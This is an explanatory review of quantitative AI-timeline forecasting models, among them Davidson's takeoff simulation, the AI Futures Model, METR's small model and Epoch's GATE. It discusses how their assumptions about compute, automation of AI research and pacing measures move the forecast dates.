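*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, the post that introduced Davidson's simulation, describes Cotra's method as combining three factors. The first is the amount of compute needed to train AGI. Cotra used estimates of the human brain's computation to assign probabilities to different amounts that might be enough with 2020 algorithms, and left some probability that no amount would be enough. The second is algorithmic progress, which lowers the requirement at a steady rate. The third is the size of the largest training run, which grows as hardware gets cheaper and developers spend more. AGI becomes possible in the year when the largest run meets the requirement.

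Cotra's milestone was "transformative AI", which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Davidson assumes that AGI takes ten times as much effective compute as transformative AI, so the gap between the two median dates understates how much sooner the simulation predicts a given milestone.

In Cotra's projection, hardware and algorithms each become twice as efficient every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run rises to about $200 billion and then grows by only 3 percent a year. From then on, effective compute grows about tenfold every four years, so each tenfold increase in the compute required for AGI delays it by about four years. These growth rates are fixed in advance, so the date would stay the same even if AI were doing half of all AI research.

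### The loop

Davidson made two major changes. Research spending now determines how fast hardware and algorithms improve, and AI does part of the research before it reaches AGI. The simulation, called the Full Takeoff Model, repeats four steps:

1. Multiply software efficiency, operations per dollar and dollars spent to get the effective compute of the largest training run.
2. Work out what share of tasks AI can do at that level of effective compute.
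3. Calculate how much research people and AI do together, and how much the economy produces.
4. Raise software efficiency, operations per dollar and spending accordingly, and start again.

Epoch AI programmed the simulation. The simulation's mathematical summary, *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, lists three production functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research, and software research. They have the same general form as Korinek and Suh's, and each combines capital, human labor, and AI. The labor supply and general productivity still come from outside the model.

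Hardware and software both follow a semi-endogenous growth law. Davidson estimates from past data that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research yields roughly five doublings of operations per dollar. For software, each doubling of research yields only about 1.25 doublings of efficiency, though this estimate rests on less reliable data.

Hardware responds slowly to new money because the model counts all research spending to date. If growth in yearly spending jumps from 5 percent to 17 percent, the cumulative total takes about eight years to reach a growth rate of 10 percent.

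Automation speeds up research in two ways. People can concentrate on the tasks that AI can't do. With an automated share f, this multiplies output by at least 1/(1−f), the speedup in METR's example of tasks that can't replace each other. AI can also do far more of the automated tasks than people ever did. How much this helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. With unlimited AI:

largest gain = 1 ÷ (1 − f)^(1/(1−σ))

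Davidson's best guess for σ is equivalent to two thirds, which makes the exponent 3. Automating 20 percent of tasks then multiplies output by 1.25 to 2, automating half by 2 to 8, and automating three quarters by 4 to 64.

These figures leave out equipment, which also limits output. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGIs without additional machines would raise GDP about sixfold and speed up hardware research a hundredfold. In software research, the equivalent of machines is the compute available for experiments.

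In Davidson's simulation, economic growth also increases spending on AI. If automation raises GDP growth from 3 to 7 percent, spending on the largest training run grows four percentage points faster. Korinek and Suh's model does not include this effect.

### The FLOP gap

The second step of the loop requires a rule that converts effective compute into the share of tasks AI can do. Davidson assumes that, with 2020 algorithms, AI needs 10^36 FLOP to do all cognitive tasks and 10^32 FLOP to do 20 percent of them, and interpolates between these two points. The difference between the two requirements, a factor of 10,000, is called the FLOP gap.

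Davidson's definition of AGI covers only cognitive tasks, not everything humans can do. The full version, *Takeoff speeds report*, counts a plumber's diagnosis of a leak as cognitive, but not the physical repair. It weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020. AI counts as able to do a task if organizations could profitably adapt their work to use it within a year. Automating the task also requires enough computing power to replace everyone who does it.

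Davidson defines "takeoff" as the time from AI that could automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. The choice of 20 percent is somewhat arbitrary. Davidson thinks that 5 percent could reflect a single success such as self-driving vehicles, and that by 50 percent AI might already have transformed the economy. At 20 percent, AI could add roughly $10 trillion a year to world GDP.

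The length of takeoff depends on the FLOP gap. Dividing the gap by the yearly growth of effective compute gives about eight years with human investment alone, and a more detailed calculation with additional bottlenecks gives twelve. Help from AI shortens takeoff to about five years.

A toy model in the report explains most of the reduction. Suppose each further task takes the same amount of progress, and research speeds up in proportion to 1/x, where x is the share of tasks AI can't yet do. Takeoff starts with x at 0.8. Without AI's help, crossing the remaining distance would take 0.8 units of time. With its help:

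time = ½ × 0.8² = 0.32

The transition is therefore 2.5 times as fast, which is also what the full simulation shows.

For a given training requirement, a wider gap makes takeoff slower but brings AGI sooner. If AGI needs 10^36 FLOP and the gap is four powers of ten, AI can do a fifth of cognitive tasks at 10^32. If the gap is only two, AI doesn't reach that point until 10^34, so people have to make more of the progress towards AGI with little help from AI. In Davidson's simulations, narrowing the gap enough to shorten takeoff by two years delays AGI by three years.

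The evidence for a gap of four powers of ten is weak. GPT-3's training run used about 300 times as much compute as GPT-2's, and Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about five powers of ten. Data on human brains suggest about two powers of ten. People with 10 percent larger brains score roughly five IQ points higher, and a "heroic" extrapolation gives 120 more points for a brain ten times larger. Davidson considers anything from one to eight powers of ten plausible.

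In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of the draft says the gap is probably the model's most important input and objects to much of this evidence. The relevant distance is between the easiest and the hardest useful tasks for AI, and progress within a single skill may be weak evidence of it. AI could already beat the best human Go players when it could barely begin many other tasks. The reviewer also argues that several of Davidson's estimates are lower bounds, which shouldn't be averaged as if they were best guesses. If so, the gap is probably wider than four, and takeoff would last longer than Davidson expects.

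### The forecast in 2023

To account for uncertainty, Davidson and Epoch AI used a Monte Carlo simulation with 10,000 runs. They then repeated the exercise with a much lower training requirement:

| Percentile | Full automation, median requirement 10^36 | Takeoff, years | Full automation, median requirement 10^31 | Takeoff, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2029 | 0.8 | 2027 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 2032 | 1.2 | 2028 | 0.7 |
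| 50% | 2043 | 2.9 | 2033 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 2070 | 7.6 | 2044 | 3.9 |
| 90% | 2100 or later | 12.5 | 2054 | 6.1 |

"Full automation" here means that AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks. The takeoff columns leave out runs in which this doesn't happen by 2100. Each column is sorted separately, so the runs with the earliest dates may not have the shortest takeoffs. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports slightly different medians, 2045 for the date and 3.6 years for takeoff.

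The median takeoff of about three years is shorter than the five years in the run with Davidson's best guesses. One reason is that the gap can't be wide if the training requirement is low. A wide gap would then mean that AI could already automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks in 2023, when it was clearly far from doing so. This constraint lowers the median gap to 3.3 powers of ten. Another reason is that research may be easier to automate than other work. By the time AI can do 20 percent of tasks in the economy, it might do 40 percent of those in AI research, which *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* estimates would make that research about 1.8 times as fast.

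Most of the acceleration comes very late. The median doubling times in the simulations are:

| Years before full automation | Operations per dollar | Software efficiency | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 years | 2.9 years | 21.1 years |
| 5 | 2.7 years | 2.4 years | 8.4 years |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 1 | 0.3 years | 0.2 years | 0.7 years |

In this scenario, hardware and software would still be progressing at a nearly normal pace five years before full automation. The doubling times for world output are probably too short, because the model assumes that people use AI as soon as it is capable enough and that workers move to other tasks immediately when AI takes over theirs.

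Davidson's personal forecast allows for such delays, and for sudden jumps in capability. He keeps the median takeoff at three years but gives a 10 percent chance that takeoff lasts less than about four months and a 10 percent chance that it lasts more than twenty years. Takeoff describes only what AI could do, however. If AI is safe to use, Davidson expects its actual use to grow from 20 percent of economic tasks to more than 95 percent in about ten years.

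### When investors "wake up"

Spending in the simulation depends on whether AI can readily automate enough tasks for investors and governments to "wake up" to its potential. The summary on Open Philanthropy's site puts this threshold at 6 percent of tasks in the main text and 3 percent in a footnote. Automating 6 percent would be worth about $3 trillion a year.

After the threshold, the labor and capital in hardware research grow by 17 percent a year instead of 4, and the number of people in software research grows by 25 percent instead of 20. Global spending on AI chips doubles about every three years. The largest training run's share of the world's AI computing roughly triples every year until it reaches a ceiling.

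Davidson chose these rates by looking at earlier periods of sudden demand, such as the expansion of munitions production in wartime and of American defense and space research after the Second World War. The analogies are rough, because a government funding a war doesn't need to make a profit, whereas AI companies have to persuade investors that they will get their money back.

The date of the wake-up is endogenous, since it depends on how capable AI has become, but investors then raise spending at the same rates whether AI companies earn enormous profits or none. Davidson calls this a significant weakness and the investment assumptions "hacky". For example, companies might capture too little of the value they create to pay for training runs above $5 billion, or investors might anticipate the profits and spend heavily long before AI reaches the threshold.

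The assumed response matters most if the gap is narrow. Without help from AI, effective compute grows by about 0.4 powers of ten a year when the largest run's share of the world's chips stays constant, so a gap of two powers of ten would take five years to cross. Davidson estimates two to three years because the rising share covers about one of the two powers of ten. If the gap is four powers of ten, the same rise shortens takeoff only from ten years to about eight.

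Davidson put AI investment at tens of billions of dollars in 2023, and by 2025 large technology companies were investing more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure. Genewein and colleagues estimate that spending on training has grown about 2.5-fold a year, which is close to the simulation's pace after the wake-up. It is much harder to tell whether AI had crossed the threshold when this growth began, because nobody can directly measure the share of tasks AI could readily automate.

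Later models deal with this problem in different ways. The AI Futures Model takes the future supply of compute as given, while *GATE* calculates investment by optimization.

### What moves the date

The summary gives enough comparisons to see which assumptions matter most for the date of full automation:

| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| Lower the median training requirement from 10^36 to 10^31 | About 10 years earlier |
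| Let AI speed up research and growth before AGI, unlike in Cotra's method | About 6 years earlier |
| Let AI make up for a smaller training run by thinking longer | About 5 years earlier |
| Assume faster progress in algorithms | 2 to 5 years earlier |
| Let spending on the largest run grow faster than in Cotra's method | About 2 years earlier |
| Narrow the FLOP gap enough to shorten takeoff by 2 years | About 3 years later |

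These effects overlap, so they can't be added together. The training requirement has the largest effect because it is very uncertain. Each tenfold change in it moves the median date by only about two years, half as much as in the later part of Cotra's projection, but plausible values differ by many powers of ten.

The third row reflects how much computing power would exist by the time anyone could train AGI. Under Davidson's best guesses, the world could then run about 10 trillion copies of it. Developers could therefore train a weaker system and let it use much more computation on each problem, for example by generating many answers and picking the best. In one of OpenAI's experiments on mathematics problems, choosing the best of 100 answers helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. Davidson thinks this approach could reduce the computation needed for training by a factor of 10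 to 1,000, possibly more.

Davidson ranks the training requirement as the input that most affects the length of takeoff, followed by the FLOP gap, and then by the loss from having many researchers work in parallel and the returns to software research. The ranking comes from changing one input at a time while keeping the others at their default values. The reviewer of the draft points out that this can mislead if an input's effect depends on the others. The FLOP gap is an obvious example, since it can't be wide if the training requirement is low.

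### Untested assumptions

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of forecasting methods for RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that these models assume the link between compute and AGI without demonstrating it. Estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude, and modest changes to them can move Cotra's date by decades. Davidson's simulation adds more uncertain inputs, especially how fast and how far AI can automate research. Sarma and colleagues also note that nobody has systematically replicated either model independently or tried to break it.

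The criticism about compute is the more serious of the two. Davidson assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI with 2020 algorithms, and that later improvements in algorithms only reduce that amount. The simulation also leaves out training data. If AGI depends on data that compute can't replace, or on a kind of algorithm that nobody has discovered, the simulated date could be far too early.

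The forecast could also be too late. The reviewer of the draft thought a new technique might produce AGI within the decade. The reviewer cited chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning, as an advance that a steady efficiency trend can't capture. The reviewer also doubted that better algorithms multiply the value of compute by the same factor at every scale. In one comparison, the advantage of transformers over LSTMs, an older type of neural network, grew with the size of the training run. Extending that pattern from 10^24 to 10^36 FLOP gives about 150 times more algorithmic progress than Davidson's method would count. At two years per power of ten, this would bring AGI forward by about four years.

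The simulation's assumptions are at least explicit, which Sarma and colleagues count as a strength. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* presents a website where anyone can enter different values, so a critic who thinks the training requirement is too high can lower it and see how much the date moves. The code is also public. This makes disagreements more precise, but it can't settle which values are right. For that, the reviewer suggested starting the model in 2012 to see how well it predicts the following ten years, and identifying surprising predictions that people could check by about 2027.

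Some of Davidson's growth rates already look too low. Davidson assumed that algorithmic efficiency would double every two and a half years before any acceleration, while Genewein and colleagues estimate that it triples every year. They also estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, compared with at most fivefold in Davidson's simple calculation, even after investors recognize AI's potential. According to Sarma and colleagues, analyses that apply newer trend data to these models give central dates around 2030, so the 2043 median is out of date as a forecast.

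The training requirement is harder to check before AGI exists. Forecasters can estimate it from the share of tasks that current AI can do, but they must then add an assumed FLOP gap. If AI could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks today and effective compute kept growing tenfold a year, a 100-fold gap would put AGI two years away, and a 10,000-fold gap would put it four years away. With this method, a wider gap means a later date, whereas it means an earlier one when the training requirement is fixed.

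## Simulations of AI research with an assumed supply of compute

Davidson's training requirement came largely from Cotra's comparison with the human brain. By 2025, forecasters could instead extend trends from several years of measurements of how well AI agents write software. Their models simulate research at a leading AI company and leave out the rest of the economy. The modelers enter projections of the company's computing power and staff, and the simulation derives how fast software improves and when AI takes over the research. The most detailed of these models, the AI Futures Model, came out in December 2025 with median dates for full automation of coding between 2029 and 2032. Eleven months later, its makers expected AI to take over all AI research in 2027, after seeing evidence that the model had given a less than 4 percent chance.

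### From automated coding to superintelligence

The first milestone in the AI Futures Project's model is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a company trying to build AGI. The project estimates the effective compute needed to train one from METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. It converts the time horizon's trend over calendar time into a trend over effective compute, extends that trend, and guesses what time horizon an Automated Coder would have. The training requirement is the effective compute at which the extended trend reaches that time horizon. This requirement is the counterpart of Davidson's 10^36 FLOP, but for a much narrower milestone than AGI.

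As the simulation runs forward in time, AI does a growing share of the coding before it can do all of it, so researchers get their experiments running sooner. But experiments also need chips, so a company whose programmers became a hundred times faster would soon be limited by the capacity of its data centers.

In the next stage, AI acquires research taste, the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Better taste lets the company make more progress with the same chips. The stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes all of the company's human researchers obsolete. How long this takes depends on how good AI's taste already is when the Automated Coder arrives, how quickly it improves, and how much automated coding speeds up research in the meantime.

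After that, AI improves itself without people. Its taste gets better, but good ideas also get harder to find, and the model measures the net effect by how long each doubling of research speed takes. With the median values and no help from additional compute or better coding, each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the one before. If the first took six months, five doublings would take 3.7 years. In 38 percent of simulations the doublings get shorter, and in 17 percent each takes at most 70 percent as long as the one before. At exactly 70 percent, again starting from six months, five doublings would take less than a year and a half and infinitely many would take 20 months, so only the limits of intelligence or hardware would stop the process.

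The milestone closest to AGI is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but the definition excludes physical work. The AI Futures Project calls its conversion from research skill to general skill very rough.

The simulation uses projections of the company's compute and number of human researchers to calculate software efficiency, the automated share of coding, research taste and the dates. Both projections grow more slowly in later years, so if AI falls just short of the requirement around 2030, it can take decades to reach it. Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, gave the Automated Coder a 10 percent chance of arriving by mid-2027 and a 10 percent chance of arriving after 2085.

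### How the forecasts moved

An earlier model by the same group, made for their scenario *AI 2027*, put a slightly more demanding coding milestone in January 2027. With median values, the new model put it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project broke the five years down as follows:

| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| Less speedup of research from AI before it fully automates coding | About 2 years later |
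| Slower projected growth of compute and staff | About 1 year later |
| Compute for experiments counts as an input to research | About 1 year later |
| New estimates, mostly for the time horizon trend | About 1 year later |

Only 0.6 of the five years came from time horizons growing more slowly than expected. Part of the largest change came from correcting a mistake. In the old model, the modelers had unknowingly assumed that permanently doubling research effort would permanently double the growth rate of software, which ignores diminishing returns.

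With Lifland's parameter values, the new model gave a median date of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. Lifland then moved the forecast to 2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and for shortages of training data. Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster on the project, had a median of late 2029.

By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median had moved to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes these changes to METR's revised measurements and to new models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, that continued the fast trend that began in 2024. Both forecasters now thought the time horizon was doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half as they had estimated earlier. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the time horizon required of an Automated Coder, at 80 percent reliability, from three years of work to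 one.

A simple calculation shows roughly how much each change matters. Suppose AI can now do one-hour tasks at that reliability, and a working year has 2,000 hours. Task length must then double 12.6 times to reach three years of work, which takes 69 months at the old pace and 50 at the new one. Lowering the requirement to one year saves another six months. So most of the shift comes from measurements of how fast AI is improving, and the rest from a changed opinion about what coding requires.

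In August the AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate the requirement, because nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which the forecasters prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. In its simplest form:

months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂[(required uplift − 1) ÷ (current uplift − 1)]

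Kokotajlo used a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. These values give 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder at about May 2028. If the current uplift were only 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers roughly the lowest plausible value, it would arrive about two years later. Uplift is hard to measure. Anthropic employees reported that theirs rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but they may well be exaggerating.

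All three methods gave similar dates, which reassured the forecasters somewhat. They had tried not to look at the results while choosing their inputs, but acknowledged that they might have been biased toward their existing views. Their comparison of events with *AI 2027* also suggested a similar date. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on quantitative measures was about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario, and later raised this to 75 percent. At that speed, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

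### The surprise of November 2026

In early November METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had implied a less than 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November.

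They now expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows AI down. In the model that milestone comes after the Automated Coder, so coding would be fully automatic by then too. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. They compared several methods:

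| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speedup that AI company staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that AI does at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations that show a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The February date deserves the least trust. If fewer than 4 percent of simulations match what happened, those that do have unusual values for many inputs at once, and in this model the values that make early automation powerful also tend to make later progress fast. Keeping only the matching simulations is the right way to learn from the evidence if the model's structure is sound, but a surprise this large is also a reason to doubt the structure, and Lifland and colleagues couldn't settle what had gone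 wrong. When they also required the speedup to have been only 1.2-fold in May, the date moved later.

The simpler methods don't depend on the full model, but much of their data comes from one company. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, suspects that Anthropic's progress sped up partly because it had more compute for experiments. Compute is an outside input in these models, so any acceleration that came from extra compute would be weak evidence about automation. Tadepalli also objects to the step from automated AI research to AI that outperforms experts at everything. That step may depend on data that AI companies can't easily collect from other fields, and METR's report has no bearing on it. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, makes a similar distinction, treating the report as strong evidence that AI research will soon be automated and moderate evidence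 that progress would keep accelerating afterwards.

### METR's model with eight parameters

METR had published a much smaller model in February 2026. It treats AI research as a single kind of work, with no separate research taste. When AI does a share f of the tasks, a staff of L people gets as much done as L ÷ (1−f) people would without AI, and software improves according to:

growth rate of software = [L ÷ (1−f)]^α × C^ζ ÷ S^φ

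Here C is compute and S software efficiency. The exponents α and ζ govern how much research gains from more labor and more compute, and φ how much harder each advance becomes. The automated share follows an S-shaped curve:

f ÷ (1−f) = (effective compute ÷ effective compute at which AI does half the tasks)^v

A larger v means that AI takes over tasks faster as it improves. The automated share approaches 100 percent but never reaches it, an assumption METR chose to be conservative.

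METR assumed that AI could do between a quarter and a half of research tasks in January 2026. With every value in the middle of its range, reaching 99 percent of tasks takes another 6.3 powers of ten of effective compute. Software was improving fivefold a year and compute was growing 2.6-fold, which together add 1.1 powers of ten a year. At that rate, AI would reach 99 percent in September 2031. The median in METR's simulations is later, in the second half of 2032, because compute grows more slowly after 2029 and each software advance takes more research than the last.

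METR's date depends largely on its projection for compute, and less on automation. At mid-range values, α is about 0.21, so automating 99 percent of the work, which is like having a hundred times the staff, makes research only 2.7 times as productive. Growth in compute alone nearly doubles research output every year.

The small α also makes the November evidence hard to fit. AI would have to do about 92 percent of research tasks for automation to speed up software progress by a factor of 1.7. Either AI already does close to that share at Anthropic, or labor matters more than METR assumed in February, or something other than AI caused much of the acceleration.

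### Whether more detail helps

METR's main complaint about the larger model is that a single parameter, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. This parameter determines whether each doubling of the time horizon takes less or more effective compute than the one before. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and an Automated Coder is twelve doublings away. If every doubling takes four months, the Automated Coder arrives in four years. It arrives in 2.4 years if each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, and in 7.1 years if each takes 10 percent more.

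The AI Futures Project expects each doubling of AI's time horizon to be easier than the last, because equally hard doublings would never produce an infinite time horizon, which AI would need to beat people at tasks of any length. Kokotajlo reported in December 2025 that switching to equally hard doublings, with all other inputs the same, delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. Combining equally hard doublings with the faster doubling time of recent models moved it to 2030.

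METR doubts that anyone can estimate this parameter well, because the time horizon itself is poorly defined. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* supports this doubt. It estimates that AI's time horizon on software tasks with easily checked results is about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, while its author had expected a factor of only four. A factor of 20 is more than four doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at the recent pace.

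The inputs that matter most in METR's model are φ and v. Raising φ to 0.9, near the top of its range, still gives 2034, and slow automation alone pushes the date past 2036 only if v is close to its lowest value. METR concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people slow it down. That conclusion seems too strong, because METR built its model from the AI Futures Model and took its ranges from other forecasting models and from informally asking people, so its agreement with the AI Futures Model is not independent confirmation.

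The larger model can be used for questions that METR's smaller one can't. METR's model leaves out research taste, so it can't represent AI researchers becoming far better than people, and METR doesn't use it for anything after that point. Writing out each step also exposes mistakes, such as the neglect of diminishing returns in the *AI 2027* model. But for a rough date, most of the 33 parameters add guesses without changing the answer much.

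### What happens to the date if compute slows

Researchers can use a model that derives the date of AGI to calculate how a chip shortage would affect that date, simply by changing the projection for compute. They can't do this if they just assume that AGI arrives in, say, 2032. Whitfill and colleagues derived a simple rule for the calculation, using METR's time horizon as the measure of capability.

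They assume that the time horizon depends only on effective compute. If a 1 percent increase in effective compute lengthens the time horizon by ε percent, then:

growth of time horizon = ε × (growth of training compute + growth of software)

With compute for experiments as the only research effort, the research law from the first section makes software grow at λ/φ times the rate of that compute in the long run. If compute for training and compute for experiments grow at the same rate:

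growth of time horizon = ε × (1 + λ/φ) × growth of compute

Everything before the last term is constant, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/φ at OpenAI. With these values, ten times the compute makes the time horizon about eight times as long. A factor of 2.8 comes directly from larger training runs, and the rest comes from the better algorithms that more experiments produce.

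The rule requires ε to stay constant as AI improves. It seems to have done so between 2019 and 2025, since compute and the time horizon both grew at steady rates. In the two model families that Whitfill and colleagues tested, a single value of ε explained 91 percent of the variation in time horizon, or 95 percent after they corrected for inefficient training. The largest models had slightly shorter time horizons than this fit predicts. If the trend is really flattening, a compute slowdown would delay one-week tasks by seven years instead of two.

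The delays also grow with the difficulty of the milestone. If growth slows in a given year:

delay = years that would have remained at the old pace × (old growth ÷ new growth − 1)

If growth halves at the start of 2028, a milestone due at the start of 2029 slips by one year, and one due at the start of 2033 slips by five. AI reaches 80 percent reliability on one-month tasks later than it reaches 50 percent, so OpenAI's projected spending delays the 80 percent milestone by longer.

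Whitfill and colleagues also tested a case in which research needs people as well as compute. If compute growth halves while OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, the time horizon grows 45 percent more slowly instead of 50, so including human researchers barely changes the result.

AIs that do research could change this a great deal. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI that puts the weight of labor in research at 0.67 and that of compute at 0.33, whereas METR's model uses a labor weight between 0.12 and 0.35. With a labor weight of 0.67 and METR's other values, automating 99 percent of the work would make research 16 times as productive, rather than 2.7 times. Software progress could then speed up even while compute growth slowed, and the rule would fail. The dispute about what caused Anthropic's acceleration matters here. If AI labor caused most of it, compute is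 not the only input that matters and the projected delays are too long. If compute for experiments caused it, as Tadepalli suspects, the rule is more likely to hold.

### Why a six-week delay costs two or three days

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would put off its next model's pretraining, the first and broadest phase of training, by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, but thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

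The effect is so small because research continues during the delay. Since August, the AI Futures Model has simulated training runs, and a software improvement takes effect only when the company trains a model with it. A run that starts six weeks late can use six more weeks of discoveries, so the company makes up most of the lost progress once the run is finished. Until then, its researchers work with an assistant only slightly worse than the one they would have had. The loss is about the same as if research had run 6 percent slower for six weeks.

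Pretraining is also only one source of progress. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) discusses a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist to cap how good pretraining may get. One acknowledged weakness of the proposal is that companies can keep advancing by other means. Postponing a training run doesn't leave most of a company's chips idle either. In one calculation, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training takes a tenth of the compute OpenAI uses for research and development, and that experiments take the rest.

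Other measures interfere more with the research itself. Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran such waits through the AI Futures Project's model to see how they would affect the arrival of superintelligence. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, made a rough estimate for a cap on the compute that companies may spend on making AI more capable:

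| Measure | Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Start one pretraining run six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| Wait 14 days with every new model | Superhuman AI Researcher | About 2 weeks |
| Wait 14 days with every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| Wait 60–90 days with every new model | Superhuman AI Researcher | About 2 months |
| Wait 60–90 days with every new model | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 3.5–5 months |
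| Wait 60 days with every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| Cap capabilities research at 15 percent of compute from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

A waiting period applies to every new model, so the losses add up, and superintelligence is delayed by more than twice the length of the wait. The delay would be even longer if researchers couldn't keep using the previous model. The cap has the largest effect because it takes compute away from experiments. In an example from Larsen and Dean, a company spends 64 percent of its compute on capabilities research. With METR's mid-range value for ζ, cutting that share to 15 percent would at first slow research to a little over a third of its previous speed.

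These estimates all assume that AI research is about to accelerate sharply, so the order of the measures is more reliable than the number of days. They also leave out any customers Anthropic might lose by releasing a model late, and the chips that revenue from those customers would have bought.

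## The GATE model of AI investment, automation and growth

METR's model and the AI Futures Model need the user to enter how much computing power AI companies will have, whereas Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) calculates it. GATE models the whole world economy from 2025. Each year an imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption, factories, AI chips and research, and the date of full automation follows from these choices. With Epoch's default inputs, the planner immediately puts a fifth or more of world output into AI, and the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027. Epoch considers these numbers unrealistic, but they follow from a fairly standard growth model, so the assumptions that produce them are worth examining.

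### From money to effective compute

The planner can raise effective compute by buying more AI chips, by paying for research on better chips, or by paying for research on better algorithms. Write Q for the number of operations that the world's AI chips can perform in a year and S for software efficiency, which is one at the start of 2025. Effective compute is C = Q × S, and each year it changes by:

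change in C = C × growth rate of S − 0.3 × C + I × H × S

The first term is software progress, which makes every existing chip more useful. The second is the loss of about 30 percent of chips a year, a rate based on how long graphics chips lasted in the Titan supercomputer. The third is new chips, where I is the money spent on them and H is the number of operations a year that each dollar buys. H appears only in this term because a better chip design doesn't improve chips already in a data center.

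Epoch's default inputs start software growth at 70 percent a year. If new chips add 60 percent to the existing stock, effective compute grows at 70 − 30 + 60, or 100 percent a year.

H and S follow the research law from the first section, with research effort measured in dollars. The exponent λ is 0.14, so doubling a research budget speeds up progress by only 10 percent. Epoch started with data on the chess program Stockfish, which suggest a λ of about 0.4 for human researchers, and multiplied this by 0.35 because research labor grows less than proportionally with spending.

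Progress also slows as it approaches an assumed limit of 10,000 times the 2025 level for software and 100,000 times for hardware. Once software has improved a hundredfold, it is halfway to its limit on a logarithmic scale and progresses at half the rate that the research law alone would give.

Buying chips quickly is expensive, since a new chip factory takes about two years to build. If the planner adds a fraction x of the existing stock in one year, the cost is:

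cost = price of the existing stock × [(1 + 2x)⁴ − 1] ÷ 8

In GATE, expanding the stock of chips by 10 percent in a year costs about a third more than the chips' list price, and doubling it costs ten times the list price. If a world that adds half its existing stock every year multiplies its spending by fifty, it gets only about four times as many new chips. The exponent of 4 is a judgment about how hard the chip industry is to expand. Epoch uses the conventional exponent of 2 for ordinary capital.

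### From effective compute to automated tasks

The planner splits effective compute between training AI and using it. *GATE* treats training as a single run that keeps growing. This simplification introduces little error because compute rises so fast that the latest additions make up most of the total.

More training lets AI do more tasks. As in Davidson's simulation, the automated share depends on the training requirement and the FLOP gap, and the rule resembles Korinek and Suh's. Write G for the FLOP gap and d for the distance that remains to the training requirement, both in powers of ten. While d is between G and zero:

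automated share = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (G − d) ÷ G

Here f₀ is the share of tasks that machines could do at the start, which Epoch sets at 10 percent. Suppose the gap is four powers of ten, and effective compute is two powers of ten short of the requirement. AI can then do half of the tasks that machines couldn't do at the start, so the automated share is 10 + 45, or 55 percent. When d reaches zero, AI can do every task, including physical work, so meeting the requirement means reaching AGI in the full sense.

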